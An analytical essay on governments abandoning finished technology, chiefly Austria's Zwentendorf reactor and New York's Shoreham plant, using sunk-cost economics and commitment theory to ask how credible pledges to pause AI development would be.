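# States That Gave Up Finished Technology for Security Reasons, and What It Implies for Promises to Pause AI

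## What it takes to give up something already built

Governments have sometimes refused to use, or have removed, technology that was already built and paid for. Austria had finished a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf when voters rejected its start-up in a 1978 referendum, and the reactor has never run. New York State gave up a finished reactor at Shoreham, on Long Island. At Barnwell, South Carolina, American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons stopped a plant for reprocessing spent reactor fuel. The Soviet Union dismantled a large radar station near Krasnoyarsk, and South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons. More recently, governments have rejected the Hong Kong branch of a Pacific undersea cable, Chinese equipment in working telecom networks, and Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany.

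AI developers have at times promised to halt work on a system that proved too dangerous, and campaigners have asked governments to force them to. By the time anyone has to keep such a promise, the developer will probably have spent a great deal of money on the system, and it is unclear whether a company or government would then pause, withdraw or scrap it. Past decisions to give up finished technology are imperfect evidence on this question. They show who gave up an expensive finished asset, by what legal step, who paid for it, and whether the decision lasted. Several depended on an operating approval, the last licence, certificate or vote that an owner needs before using a finished asset.

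### The decision rule

A sunk cost is money already spent that nobody can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates this with two friends who have tickets to a football match. One won his ticket in a radio contest, and the other paid twelve dollars for his. When a blizzard begins, the winner wants to stay at home, but his friend insists on going so as not to waste the twelve dollars. According to standard economics, the winner is right, because the twelve dollars are gone whether the friends go or not. Only the snowstorm and the pleasure of the match should affect their decision.

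Even a government that ignored sunk costs would find a finished plant harder to give up than a plan on paper. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let K be the cost of construction, V the value of operating the plant over its life, C the cost of running it, D the cost of abandoning it (contract penalties, clean-up and compensation), and H the harm the government expects from its operation, weighted by its probability.

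Before construction, going ahead is worth V − C − K − H and staying out is worth nothing. Stopping therefore pays if

H > V − C − K.

After completion, K has gone either way and drops out of the comparison. Operating is now worth V − C − H, while abandoning costs D. Stopping pays only if

H > V − C + D.

In an invented example, V = 10, C = 2, K = 5 and D = 1, all in billions. Before construction, the government should stop if it expects harm above 3. Once the plant is finished, it should stop only if it expects harm above 9. If the plant is half-built and abandoning it costs 0.5, the threshold is 6.

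| Stage | Already spent | Left to spend | Cost of abandoning | Stopping pays if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Half built | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Finished | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The danger is the same in every row, but the value that the remaining money will buy changes. Suppose that new evidence arrives after completion and puts the expected harm at 5. The government will wish that nobody had built the plant, but it will still be right to run it. So finished assets are hard to give up even for a decision-maker who ignores sunk costs perfectly.

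Arkes and Blumer reprint a remark from around 1981 by a nuclear industry executive, who said the trick was to start building new plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. By the time opponents challenged the licence, the executive said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and nobody in their right mind would stop the industry. Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational, which seems a little harsh. It would be irrational to finish a plant *because of* the money already spent on it, but an opponent who never made that mistake would still face a threshold of 9 instead of the original 3.

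Real decision-makers bear only some of the costs and receive only some of the benefits, whereas the rule assumes they bear and receive them all. Their threshold for stopping therefore depends on who bears the loss. Of the 8 that the finished plant is worth after running costs, suppose 5 goes to a private owner and 3 to the public. A government that counts only the public's share will stop at any harm above 4 (the 3, plus the 1 for abandonment). If a court then orders it to compensate the owner for the lost 5, the threshold returns to 9.

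### People who do not ignore sunk costs

Many decision-makers let money already spent sway them, and some defend doing so in public. In 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing funds for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, Senator Denton argued that ending a project that had already absorbed $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer, who quote the speech, allow that he may have had other motives, but add that he presumably chose the argument he thought would persuade.

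Psychologists call this tendency escalation of commitment, and laboratory work on it goes back to Staw (1976), *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Business students played an executive at a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. Half then read five years of results in which their chosen division recovered while the other sank further into loss, and half read the reverse. Staw then gave them another $20 million to split as they liked. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) gives the figures for the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves: they put 64.8% of the new money into their original division after bad news and 46.0% after good news. The difference was smaller among students who read that somebody else had made the first choice.

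Staw's finding has not replicated well. Armstrong and colleagues obtained his case materials, changed the topic from research to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons on 365 students. In the first, with MBA students, the share was 57.8% after bad news and 58.8% after good. Bad news raised the share in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant. Armstrong and colleagues also objected that the original design never gave students enough information to tell which division was the better investment, so either choice was defensible.

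Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment using a Polish translation of his text. Their 365 participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Unlike Staw, they did not ask the participants responsible for that choice to justify it. That omission could matter if escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, although Armstrong and colleagues kept the step and still found little effect.

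Other recent studies give Staw's finding more support. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people react differently to bad news when it comes with a financial loss and they made the first investment themselves. Personal responsibility probably has an effect under some conditions, but the effect is too fragile to support a confident claim that, for example, a newly elected government will find it easier to cancel its predecessor's project.

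The best-known experiment on sunk cost itself is more solid, at least in the size of the effect. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is also invisible to radar, and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research money. A different group read that the company had spent nothing yet and that an employee was proposing to use a last $1 million on such a plane, with the rival's plane already on the market. Only 10 of 60 said yes. When the student was no longer the company's president in the story, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane and 2 of 37 wanted to start it. Having taken an economics course made no difference to students' answers on a similar question about ski trips.

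The comparison is flawed, however, because the first group could get a finished plane for a final instalment, while the second had to pay for the whole plane. Arkes and Blumer saw part of this problem and reran the fresh version with a budget of $10 million, in case students had assumed that a $1 million plane would be a bad one. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But the first group still had a much better bargain, because a small further payment bought them the same product. In the terms of the table above, the two groups differ both in what they have spent and in what they have left to spend.

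Conlon and Garland (1993) gave people separate information about how much money had gone into a research project and how near it was to completion, which always move together in the radar-plane story. People's willingness to continue seemed to depend on nearness to completion, not on the money already spent. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students, and again found a strong effect of completion and no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. *Judgment and Decision Making in Project Continuation* compared 222 experienced managers with 146 business students and found that the managers also tended more strongly to continue the closer a project was to completion. The students took little notice of the context, which is a problem for a literature that relies so heavily on students.

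Under the decision rule, finishing a nearly complete project makes sense whenever the result is worth more than the money still to be spent. It is a mistake when people want completion for its own sake. The experiments do not show how much of the completion effect is good sense and how much is error. Either way, the effect helps explain why contested projects get finished, since doubts raised when a project is 80% or 90% complete tend to come too late to stop it.

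Once an asset is finished, its owner only has to decide whether to use it. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier experiments, separates decisions about using something already paid for from decisions about continuing to fund a project.

Arkes and Blumer had tested the second sort in the field. They randomly assigned buyers of season tickets for a university theatre to pay the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less, and then counted the ticket stubs. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discounted groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. With fewer than twenty people in each group, this is weak evidence on its own, but the effect also fades over time in the pooled results.

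Across 100 measurements, Roth and colleagues found that sunk costs shifted decisions by about half a standard deviation (0.496), a moderate effect. The effect was 0.581 for decisions about using something and 0.443 for decisions about continuing a project, but the difference was not statistically significant. Delay weakened the effect on use. For continuing projects, the effect was largest when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next.

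Several problems should lower confidence in these averages. Individual results varied enormously. Roth and colleagues could not convert the data from experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, which had mostly found no effect, so they left those experiments out. They also warn that many studies of project funding mix the effect of sunk costs with other effects, such as that of project completion. They describe a large field experiment in which Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices and found no sign that people who had paid more used it more.

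It is hard to know how far these findings about ski trips and theatre tickets apply to a cabinet deciding about a reactor, though Jerry Ross and Barry Staw did later study escalation in a real project, the Shoreham reactor. The safest reading is that any psychological pull from money already spent adds to the threshold of 9 in the worked example, so a government that felt no such pull would still face a threshold of 9.

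### Security risk and safety risk

The harm H can come from a security risk, which involves hostile use, spying, coercion or the spread of weapons, or from a safety risk, which involves accident or malfunction. The cable, the telecom equipment and the pipeline raised security risks, and so did the reprocessing plant at Barnwell, because reprocessing separates plutonium that could go into a bomb. The arguments over the Zwentendorf and Shoreham reactors were mostly about accidents, so those two are not strictly security cases. They are included because the calculation involved in abandoning a finished asset is the same for either kind of harm, and because few governments have given up anything so large and so nearly ready to use.

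The difference still affects how people estimate H. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and outsiders can check their work. A security risk depends on what another government intends to do. Much of the evidence may be classified, so the public often has to take the estimate on trust. A war or a change of leadership abroad can double H in a week, even though the pipe or cable hasn't changed. H can also fall again, and then the owner will come back and ask for permission.

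### Mothballing and dismantling

What happens then depends on whether the asset was mothballed, meaning kept unused but restorable, or dismantled, meaning taken apart so that restoring it would cost about as much as building it again.

Suppose the government in the worked example expects harm above 9 and mothballs the finished plant, which would cost 1 to reopen. Some years later, a new government expects less harm. Leaving aside the upkeep of the idle plant, reopening is worth 10 − 2 − 1 − H, so the new government will reopen it if it expects harm below 7. If its predecessor had dismantled the plant, the new government would have to spend the full 5 again to rebuild it, and would do so only if it expected harm below 3. Any successor whose estimate falls between 3 and 7 will therefore reopen a mothballed plant but not rebuild a dismantled one.

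Dismantling has a drawback if the first government overestimated the harm. If the true expected harm turns out to be 1, reopening a mothballed plant is worth 6, while rebuilding a dismantled one is worth only 2. This gives a cautious government that is unsure of its estimate a respectable reason to mothball. A less respectable reason is that mothballing lets it announce a closure and leave the hard part to somebody else.

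### When others can believe a promise to stop

The decision-maker described so far chooses only when the moment comes, but other people often need to know in advance what it will do. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears the victim will talk to the police. The victim sincerely promises to keep quiet, but the kidnapper can't rely on this because the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling suggested that the victim confess to something disgraceful, or do something disgraceful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he ever talked, which makes the promise believable by giving the victim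 a reason to keep it.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that governments face the same difficulty even when they mean well and have no enemy. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and announces that it won't build dams to protect any that are built. But once the houses exist, protecting them becomes sensible. People can foresee this, so they build. The plan that was best at the outset stops being best once others have acted.

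The decision rule leads to the same problem. Before construction begins, a government might promise to shut the plant if the expected harm ever rises above 5. The promise is reasonable at this stage, when the government would refuse to build at anything above 3. But once the plant is finished, shutting it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is above 9. If the estimate is 7, the government will want to break its promise, and a builder who has done the calculation will have counted on that. An AI developer that promises to shelve a model it has not yet trained is in a similar position.

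One remedy is tying hands, which means attaching a penalty to breaking a promise, for instance by putting the promise into law or by making it so publicly that breaking it would cause a scandal. Suppose the government would lose 4 in penalties and trust if it ran the plant in breach of its promise. Operating is now worth 4 less, so the threshold falls from 9 to 5, and the government will want to keep its promise to stop above 5. But a determined government can still accept the penalty or repeal the law that imposes it.

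Foreclosure removes the ability to break the promise, for example by destroying the asset. Schelling illustrated it with an army that burns the bridge behind it and so cannot retreat. Dismantling a reactor comes close to this, but somebody can always build another at full price.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) studied the related problem of how a leader can get a rival state to believe a threat. He compared tying hands, where the leader would suffer politically at home for backing down, with sinking costs, where the leader spends heavily at once, for example by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this brings a greater risk of war.

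Fearon's term "sunk-cost signal" is easy to confuse with the economist's "sunk cost", which is a past expense that should have no bearing on the next decision. In international relations, a government sends a sunk-cost signal by deliberately taking on an expense to show others that it cares about a dispute, since a government that did not care would have kept its money. A single act can involve both. When a government scraps a finished reactor, the construction money is a sunk cost in the economist's sense, so onlookers cannot learn from it how the government now rates the danger. But giving up years of electricity may persuade them that the government meant what it said.

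## Zwentendorf: the Austrian reactor that voters kept shut

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.47% to 49.53% not to start a finished nuclear power station that had its fuel ready to load. The plant stands at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 35 kilometres west of Vienna, and has never run. The vote came more than seven years before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, although some popular accounts place it afterwards, when the result would have been easier to understand.

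### A finished plant without its last permit

The project began under the conservative People's Party (ÖVP), which governed alone in the late 1960s, and continued under the Social Democrats (SPÖ), who took office in 1970. The plant's owner was a company called GKT. Verbund, the federal electricity company, owned half of GKT, and the utilities of seven provinces owned the other half.

Verbund tried to delay the plant before construction began. According to Martinovsky's thesis on the referendum, *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf* (2012), new cost figures came out in February 1971, and Verbund then asked to wait two years and build a hydroelectric dam on the Danube first. Industry and provincial politicians protested, and on 22 March 1971 the shareholders voted to build the nuclear plant.

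Construction of the boiling-water reactor, with a net output of 692 megawatts, started in April 1972. *Zwentendorf NPP*, an online profile of the plant, names Siemens KWU as the manufacturer. Over the next six years the health ministry issued 53 partial permits with more than 1,000 conditions. By the end of September 1978 the plant had passed its pre-start tests and the fuel elements were ready for loading.

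The plant still lacked its operating approval, a start-up permit under the Radiation Protection Act. *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, by the Salzburg anti-nuclear group PLAGE, says the plant had every permit it needed, but the court record contradicts this. VfGH (1983), the first of two Constitutional Court rulings on the case, quotes a lower court's finding that GKT did not yet have the start-up permit when parliament banned nuclear power. According to OGH (1985), a Supreme Court decision, GKT argued that it had met every condition and so had a right to the permit. The government disputed that too.

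### Why Kreisky asked the voters

Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, led a one-party government and could have put the start-up through parliament without asking the voters, but he seems not to have wanted to take the responsibility himself. His government had tried to settle the argument by holding public debates between scientists from October 1976 to June 1977, but these did more to mobilise critics than to reassure anybody. Heinz Fischer, a senior party colleague whom Martinovsky quotes, recalled that Kreisky kept pointing out the ÖVP's part in the project and grew more nervous or cautious as the plant neared completion, whereas the managers in the completion experiments had become less cautious as their projects neared completion.

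In 1977 the ÖVP withdrew its support for the plant it had originally approved. According to the House of Austrian History museum's page *Protests and Referendum Against the Zwentendorf Nuclear Power Plant*, Kreisky tried to win over individual ÖVP members for a vote in parliament, failed, and turned to a referendum, which his party's youth wing had proposed. The government took a clear Yes for granted, according to Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation group.

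Parliament passed a law permitting the start-up on 28 June 1978, and the lower house had to take it up again on 7 July after the upper house objected. The law then went to voters in a referendum. Austrian referendums of this kind are binding, so a No vote would prevent the law from taking effect.

Kreisky also tied the vote to his own position, though less firmly than many people remember. By his later account, when a journalist asked whether he might resign if he lost, he replied that anything was conceivable with so uncertain an outcome. This gave conservatives who had nothing against nuclear power a reason to vote No. In his memoirs, Kreisky defended himself by saying that polls had shown his supporters staying at home, and that the defeat would have been catastrophic without his intervention.

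### The arguments on each side

Supporters of the plant made the security argument. The 1973 oil crisis had shown how much harm foreign suppliers could do, and a GKT television advertisement quoted in hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* promised that nuclear power would protect Austria from extortion by such suppliers. Other supporters warned that without the plant the lights would go out, or that electricity prices would have to rise three- or fourfold to hold down demand.

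In PLAGE's view, the strongest argument for a Yes vote was "We can't waste all that money!" As worded, this is the sunk-cost fallacy, although the finished plant could have supplied years of electricity for little further spending.

Opponents argued mainly about safety. In 1962 the federal geological institute had classed the site as unsuitable, and later critics warned of earthquakes. Austria also had nowhere to put the waste. Meadows (1987), a newspaper column by the American environmental scientist Donella Meadows, describes a plan to bury it in granite under the Alps, which the villages at the chosen site rejected. Hungary, Egypt and China declined to take the waste, and the Shah of Iran was willing but then fell from power.

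Herbert Vetter, who defended the plant, in 1980 put the annual chance of an accident that killed one or two members of the public at about 1 in 20,000, and of one that killed ten at about 1 in 3 million. Such estimates depend on having identified every way a reactor can fail. A voter could also accept them and still object to the plant because it would produce waste that no one would take.

Turnout was 64.1%, and 1,606,308 people voted No. They won by about 30,000 votes, so the result would have been reversed if 15,000 people had switched sides. Kreisky called it a personal defeat and offered to resign, but his party refused and gave him wider powers. At the next election, the party won the best result in its history.

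### A harder law and an emptier plant

The No vote stopped one law from taking effect but banned nothing, and GKT's permit application was still open. Parliament closed this gap with a ban on 15 December 1978. The law, published in the official gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (1978), has only two sentences of substance: nobody may build a plant in Austria to supply electricity from nuclear fission, and nobody may start one that already exists. A second company, which had been preparing a nuclear station at St. Pantaleon, withdrew its application that month and dissolved itself.

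This was an ordinary law that a simple majority in parliament could repeal, so GKT had good reason to wait. It first looked into converting the plant to another fuel. Oil would have breached Austria's international commitments, coal would have cost as much as a new power station, and nobody could guarantee a long-term supply of gas. GKT therefore mothballed the reactor. According to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*, it kept the plant potentially operable, with a staff of 200, until 1985.

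Both sides reopened the question in 1980 with popular petitions, which parliament had to consider if they collected 200,000 signatures. The petition to repeal the ban got 421,282, or 8.0% of the electorate. A rival petition to write the ban into the constitution got only 147,016. Supporters of the plant also wanted a second referendum, and they might well have won it. In a poll of 1,500 people that summer, described by Heinz Stockinger in PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein*, 52.5% still opposed starting the plant, but 51.4% of those certain to vote were in favour.

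The second referendum never took place. A parliamentary subcommittee met thirteen times to discuss the repeal petition without reaching a conclusion, and the petition lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in April 1983. In the next term, members of parliament proposed a motion to start the plant, also without success. Early in April 1985, GKT's shareholders voted unanimously for what they called a "silent liquidation".

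The owners had given up on the plant a year before Chernobyl, and the accident ended any remaining hope of opening it. On 15 May 1986 Chancellor Fred Sinowatz told parliament that the plant would not start without another referendum. Meadows reports that support for opening it, which had stayed at about half, fell to 10%.

In 1999 parliament made the ban on building and starting nuclear power stations constitutional law, as the opponents' petition had asked nineteen years earlier. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (1999) also bans nuclear weapons. The drafting committee was unanimous, and its report, the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), explains that a later parliament should be able to abandon the policy only with an equally broad majority, meaning two-thirds. A third of the members of either house can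 also demand a referendum on any constitutional change.

This is a clear case of tying hands, but by 1999 there was little left at Zwentendorf to give up. After the liquidation vote, the company had begun selling the fuel and other parts, and the plant became a source of spare parts for similar German reactors, including Isar 1, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1. Nuclear workers have trained there since 2003 because they can practise inside a real reactor without any radiation. The regional utility EVN bought the site in 2005 and later installed solar panels expected to generate 180,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which the reactor would have produced in about sixteen minutes.

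The building is still there, and no one ever formally decided to dismantle the reactor. The mothballed reactor gradually became unusable as the owners sold equipment and the staff found other jobs. The 1999 law therefore did much more to prevent new plants than to keep the old one shut.

### What it cost and who paid

Published figures for the plant's cost range from 5.2 to 14 billion schillings, partly because they cover different things. Martinovsky puts construction at around 8 billion, and Meadows gives the same figure for the plant at completion, worth about a billion dollars in 1987. GKT claimed 7,213,998,293 schillings in compensation, plus demolition costs and interest. A reasonable figure for the finished plant is therefore 7 to 8 billion schillings.

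The 14 billion is the total cost by the end of the liquidation, including years of maintenance, although *Zwentendorf NPP* gives it as the initial cost. Another figure given for the initial cost, 5.2 billion, is hard to reconcile with the others. It may be an early budget, or it may leave out items such as interest and fuel.

If 8 and 14 billion are both right, Austria spent about 6 billion on keeping the plant idle and then closing it down, or three-quarters of what it had spent on building it. Some of that was probably interest on money already borrowed. Even so, the upkeep of the idle plant can't have been small, and the worked example in the previous section left out that kind of expense.

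GKT sought compensation from the federal government. It applied to the district court in Tulln in March 1981 and lost in February 1982 because it had no start-up permit, and therefore no right to run the plant that the ban could have removed. It appealed, and the appeal court asked the Constitutional Court (VfGH) to strike down the ban. The VfGH refused in 1983. It held that the ban restricted GKT's property but did not expropriate it, because GKT still owned the plant and was only barred from using it. It also held that the constitution did not guarantee compensation for either a restriction or an expropriation.

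The appeal court nevertheless ruled in March 1984 that the government owed GKT appropriate compensation. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which was troubled that a single company should bear the whole cost of a measure that benefited everyone, and sent the law back to the Constitutional Court. On 20 March 1986 the Constitutional Court upheld the law because GKT's shares were all in public hands, so the loss fell on the public anyway, and because the ban had not singled out any private party (VfGH, 1986). The Supreme Court then restored the Tulln decision, and a final complaint to Strasbourg failed.

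By then the federal government had already paid for part of the loss in another way. Zwentendorf threatened to make Verbund insolvent, and the federal government was its sole owner. A bill, the Austrian Parliament's *Bundesgesetz betreffend die Sanierung der Österreichischen Elektrizitätswirtschafts-Aktiengesellschaft (Verbundgesellschaft)* (1979), set aside 2,223 million schillings to cover some of Verbund's loss on the plant, using money that the government was withdrawing from two other power companies. In effect, the public bore the loss and moved money between its own accounts to cover it. This probably made the plant easier to abandon, since no private investors stood to lose their savings and no court could order the state to compensate outsiders.

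The blackouts never came. A new coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr used the grid connection meant for the reactor. Coal smoke also does harm, which a full account would have to subtract from the harm the voters avoided.

### Can so narrow a vote count as a judgement about danger?

There is a good case that it can't. The No voters made up less than a third of the electorate, and nobody knows how many of them were voting about the reactor and how many about Kreisky. Stockinger, who had campaigned for a No, thinks Kreisky's hint of resignation helped the Yes side. He notes that in the 1980 poll, most of the people who opposed the plant but would not vote were Social Democrats, apparently unwilling to go against their party. He may be right, but he was interpreting the poll as a campaigner, and it was taken two years after the vote. Meadows found that Austrians still disagreed about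 it in 1987.

The decision has outlasted every government since, as people usually reply, but that is weak evidence of how carefully voters weighed the danger in 1978. For the first seven years the country was evenly split and, as hdgö notes, both Kreisky and the government after him looked for ways to start the plant. The ban survived because they would have had to win a new majority to lift it, while their opponents only had to wait as the plant aged and cost money. Chernobyl then turned the bare majority against the plant into a consensus.

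Austria was also lucky in its timing, since a government that had managed to repeal the ban in 1981 would have had a working reactor by the time of Chernobyl, and a much harder decision to make. (Taiwan's sealed Lungmen plant has had no such quiet ending.)

The consensus has held so far. In a debate forty years after Chernobyl, the Green politician Lukas Hammer told the Austrian Parliament that its members were somewhat more united on nuclear power than on taxing the super-rich. In an undated petition, *Volksbegehren „Energieangebot erweitern“*, critics of the ban call for changing the 1999 law to let Austria build and run newer kinds of nuclear plant, while keeping the ban on splitting uranium.

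## Shoreham: a finished reactor sold for one dollar

In February 1989 the owner of a finished nuclear power station on Long Island agreed to sell it to a New York State authority for one dollar and never to run it. Two months later, federal regulators licensed the owner to run it at full power, but the owner still went through with the sale.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility that supplied the island's electricity, owned the Shoreham plant on the island's north shore. LILCO had shareholders and lenders, whereas at Zwentendorf the loss stayed among public bodies whatever the courts decided. LILCO had borrowed billions of dollars to build the plant, and the state arranged for its customers to cover most of that money.

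### From $65 million to $5.6 billion

When LILCO announced the plant in 1965, it expected to pay $65 million to $75 million. The figures below come from the New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996), except the 1977 estimate, which comes from the local television station News 12.

| Year | Planned size | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | not fixed | $65–75 million | not fixed |
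| 1967 | 540 megawatts | $124 million | 1973 |
| 1969 | 820 megawatts | $217 million | 1975 |
| 1973 | 820 megawatts | $560 million | 1977 |
| 1977 | 820 megawatts | over $1 billion | 1980 |
| 1985 | 820 megawatts | $5.6 billion | finished |

In a 1982 brochure, LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal regulators, who kept changing the safety requirements. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018), a pro-nuclear history of the plant, summarises the brochure. Each new rule could force builders to tear out parts they had already installed, which disturbed the parts next to them. Contractors would not offer fixed prices for work that might change, and parts arrived late, so crews installed whatever they had. Inflation reached 10.3% a year. Delay was especially expensive because LILCO was building with borrowed money, and borrowing costs came to $2 billion, or 36% of the final total.

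Other people blamed LILCO. Whistleblowers complained about the quality of the concrete, and a state audit in 1984 found "gross mismanagement" almost from the start. In December 1985 the Public Service Commission, the state body that sets utility rates, ruled that management's errors had caused $1.4 billion of the cost and that LILCO could not charge customers for it. That was a quarter of the total cost, so the commission apparently did not blame mismanagement for most of the overrun.

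### A veto over the evacuation plan

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, then extended emergency planning to ten miles around each plant. To get approval to operate Shoreham, LILCO had to show, together with local emergency officials, that people in that area could evacuate.

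This requirement was awkward on Long Island, which has New York City at its western end, because people living east of Shoreham could drive off the island only by heading west, towards the plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, where the plant stood, withdrew from the planning. The state under Governor Mario Cuomo also refused to approve an evacuation plan or take part in drills. Neither the county nor the state could refuse a reactor licence, but the NRC's rule required their cooperation, and by withholding it they could stop the NRC from issuing one.

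LILCO staged its own drills, with employees playing the emergency workers. Meanwhile the plant lost political support. Mike Dawidziak, a strategist who worked with the plant's opponents, told News 12 that the county legislature had gone from 16–2 in favour of the plant to 17–1 against. In a 1984 poll, nearly two-thirds of respondents said the plant should not operate. In September 1985, Hurricane Gloria left some customers without power for a week or more, which made people wonder how LILCO would handle a nuclear accident. The Chernobyl disaster happened seven months later.

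The veto depended on a rule that the federal government could change. Federal officials tested LILCO's evacuation plan in 1986 without county or state participation, and approved it. In October 1987 the NRC stopped requiring state and local governments to take part. The Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire opened after a similar dispute. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that New York's efforts to close Shoreham sped up after the rule change. The county and the state had held the plant up for four years, but they now needed another way to stop it.

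### The 5% tests

LILCO had meanwhile made its plant harder to abandon by testing the reactor. In 1985 the NRC allowed tests at up to 5% of capacity, and LILCO began them that August. Its managers thought they would probably get a full licence and that waiting would only add to the cost.

Even a brief run at low power makes a reactor's fuel and some of its parts radioactive. Before Shoreham's low-power tests, LILCO could have scrapped the plant much like any other large industrial plant. Afterwards, it had to be dismantled under federal supervision, and its slightly used fuel eventually went by barge to a power station at Limerick, Pennsylvania. Decommissioning cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the fuel cost another $115 million. Leaving the plant untested would presumably have avoided most of these costs.

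The tests raised D, the decision rule's term for the cost of abandoning the plant, and so raised the level of expected harm needed to justify stopping. There is no sign that LILCO ran them for that reason. Richard Kessel, who later chaired the authority that dismantled the reactor, called the federal decision to allow the tests one of the government's great mistakes.

### How the state bought the plant

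In July 1986 the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA). LIPA could buy LILCO's shares or take its assets by compulsory purchase, and it had to close Shoreham if it acquired the plant. In the spring of 1988 LIPA offered LILCO's shareholders $8.75 a share, then $10, then $12. LILCO's board rejected all three offers. According to TIME, the state then prepared a $7.8 billion bid for the whole company, and Cuomo gave LILCO until midnight on 25 May to sell the plant or face a takeover battle. The two sides announced a deal about an hour and a half after the deadline.

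Under the original agreement, LILCO would hand over the plant for $1 and pay more than $400 million to decommission it. In return, it would get rate increases of 5% a year for at least three years. Critics attacked these terms as too expensive for customers, and LILCO and the state reached a revised agreement on 28 February 1989. LILCO promised never to operate Shoreham and to transfer it to LIPA. The state promised to restore the company to good credit, let it raise rates by 5.4% immediately, and arrange an end to certain lawsuits against it. Regulators allowed five more increases by December 1993, and the six together raised rates by about 31%.

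LILCO received much more than the $1 sale price. The agreement allowed the company to recover $4.2 billion of Shoreham's cost from its customers over 40 years, although the plant would never supply them with electricity. Accountants call this permission a regulatory asset.

The NRC granted the full-power licence in April 1989, before LILCO's shareholders had voted on the agreement. The shareholders could have rejected it and kept a reactor that LILCO was now licensed to run, but on 28 June they voted to sell.

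The agreement was also hard to undo because LILCO sold Shoreham to LIPA, which had a legal duty to close it. LIPA had dismantled the reactor by the mid-1990s, so a more sympathetic governor could not have reopened it. GKT, by contrast, kept its reactor at Zwentendorf and spent years hoping the law would change.

### Three more years of upkeep

Dismantling could not begin until the NRC agreed. In January 1990 LILCO asked for a licence to possess the plant without operating it, and in June it joined LIPA in asking the NRC to transfer the licence. Meanwhile, federal policy was to keep the plant maintained. LIPA complained in its *Decommissioning Plan of the Long Island Power Authority* (1990) that LILCO was spending about $150 million a year to own and maintain Shoreham in line with NRC policies, and that the island's customers would end up paying.

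LIPA hoped to have the licence by July 1991 and approval for its decommissioning plan by October. The NRC granted the transfer in February 1992 and approved the plan in June, both about eight months later than LIPA had hoped. At $150 million a year, the eight-month delay cost about $100 million, and the full three years between the shareholders' vote and the start of dismantling cost about $450 million. The plant had a federal licence but would never open, and federal rules kept it largely intact for those three years at the expense of people who would never use it.

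LIPA finished decommissioning Shoreham in 1994, slightly under its budget of $186 million. It was the first commercial nuclear plant to be decommissioned in the United States. By April 1995, LIPA had sold $873,000 worth of the plant's assets, and the NRC ended the licence that May. LIPA considered turning the site into a gas-fired power station or a ferry terminal, but neither plan went ahead, and the empty buildings are still standing.

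### Who paid

LILCO reported $965 million in decommissioning, closure and property costs, including $418 million for local taxes and payments in place of taxes. The New York State Comptroller is inconsistent about whether the $965 million includes the $181.5 million for decommissioning, so giving up the plant cost between $965 million and $1.15 billion, on top of the $5.6 billion spent building it.

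Shareholders bore the $1.4 billion that the Public Service Commission had disallowed, although part of it was tax-deductible. They also went without dividends for five years, a loss that LILCO valued at about $1 billion. Customers had to pay the other $4.2 billion and the costs of closure. In 1994 Shoreham accounted for 32% of the average household's electricity bill, or $424 a year. LILCO's rates that summer were the highest in the country, at 18 cents a kilowatt-hour against a national average of 9.3.

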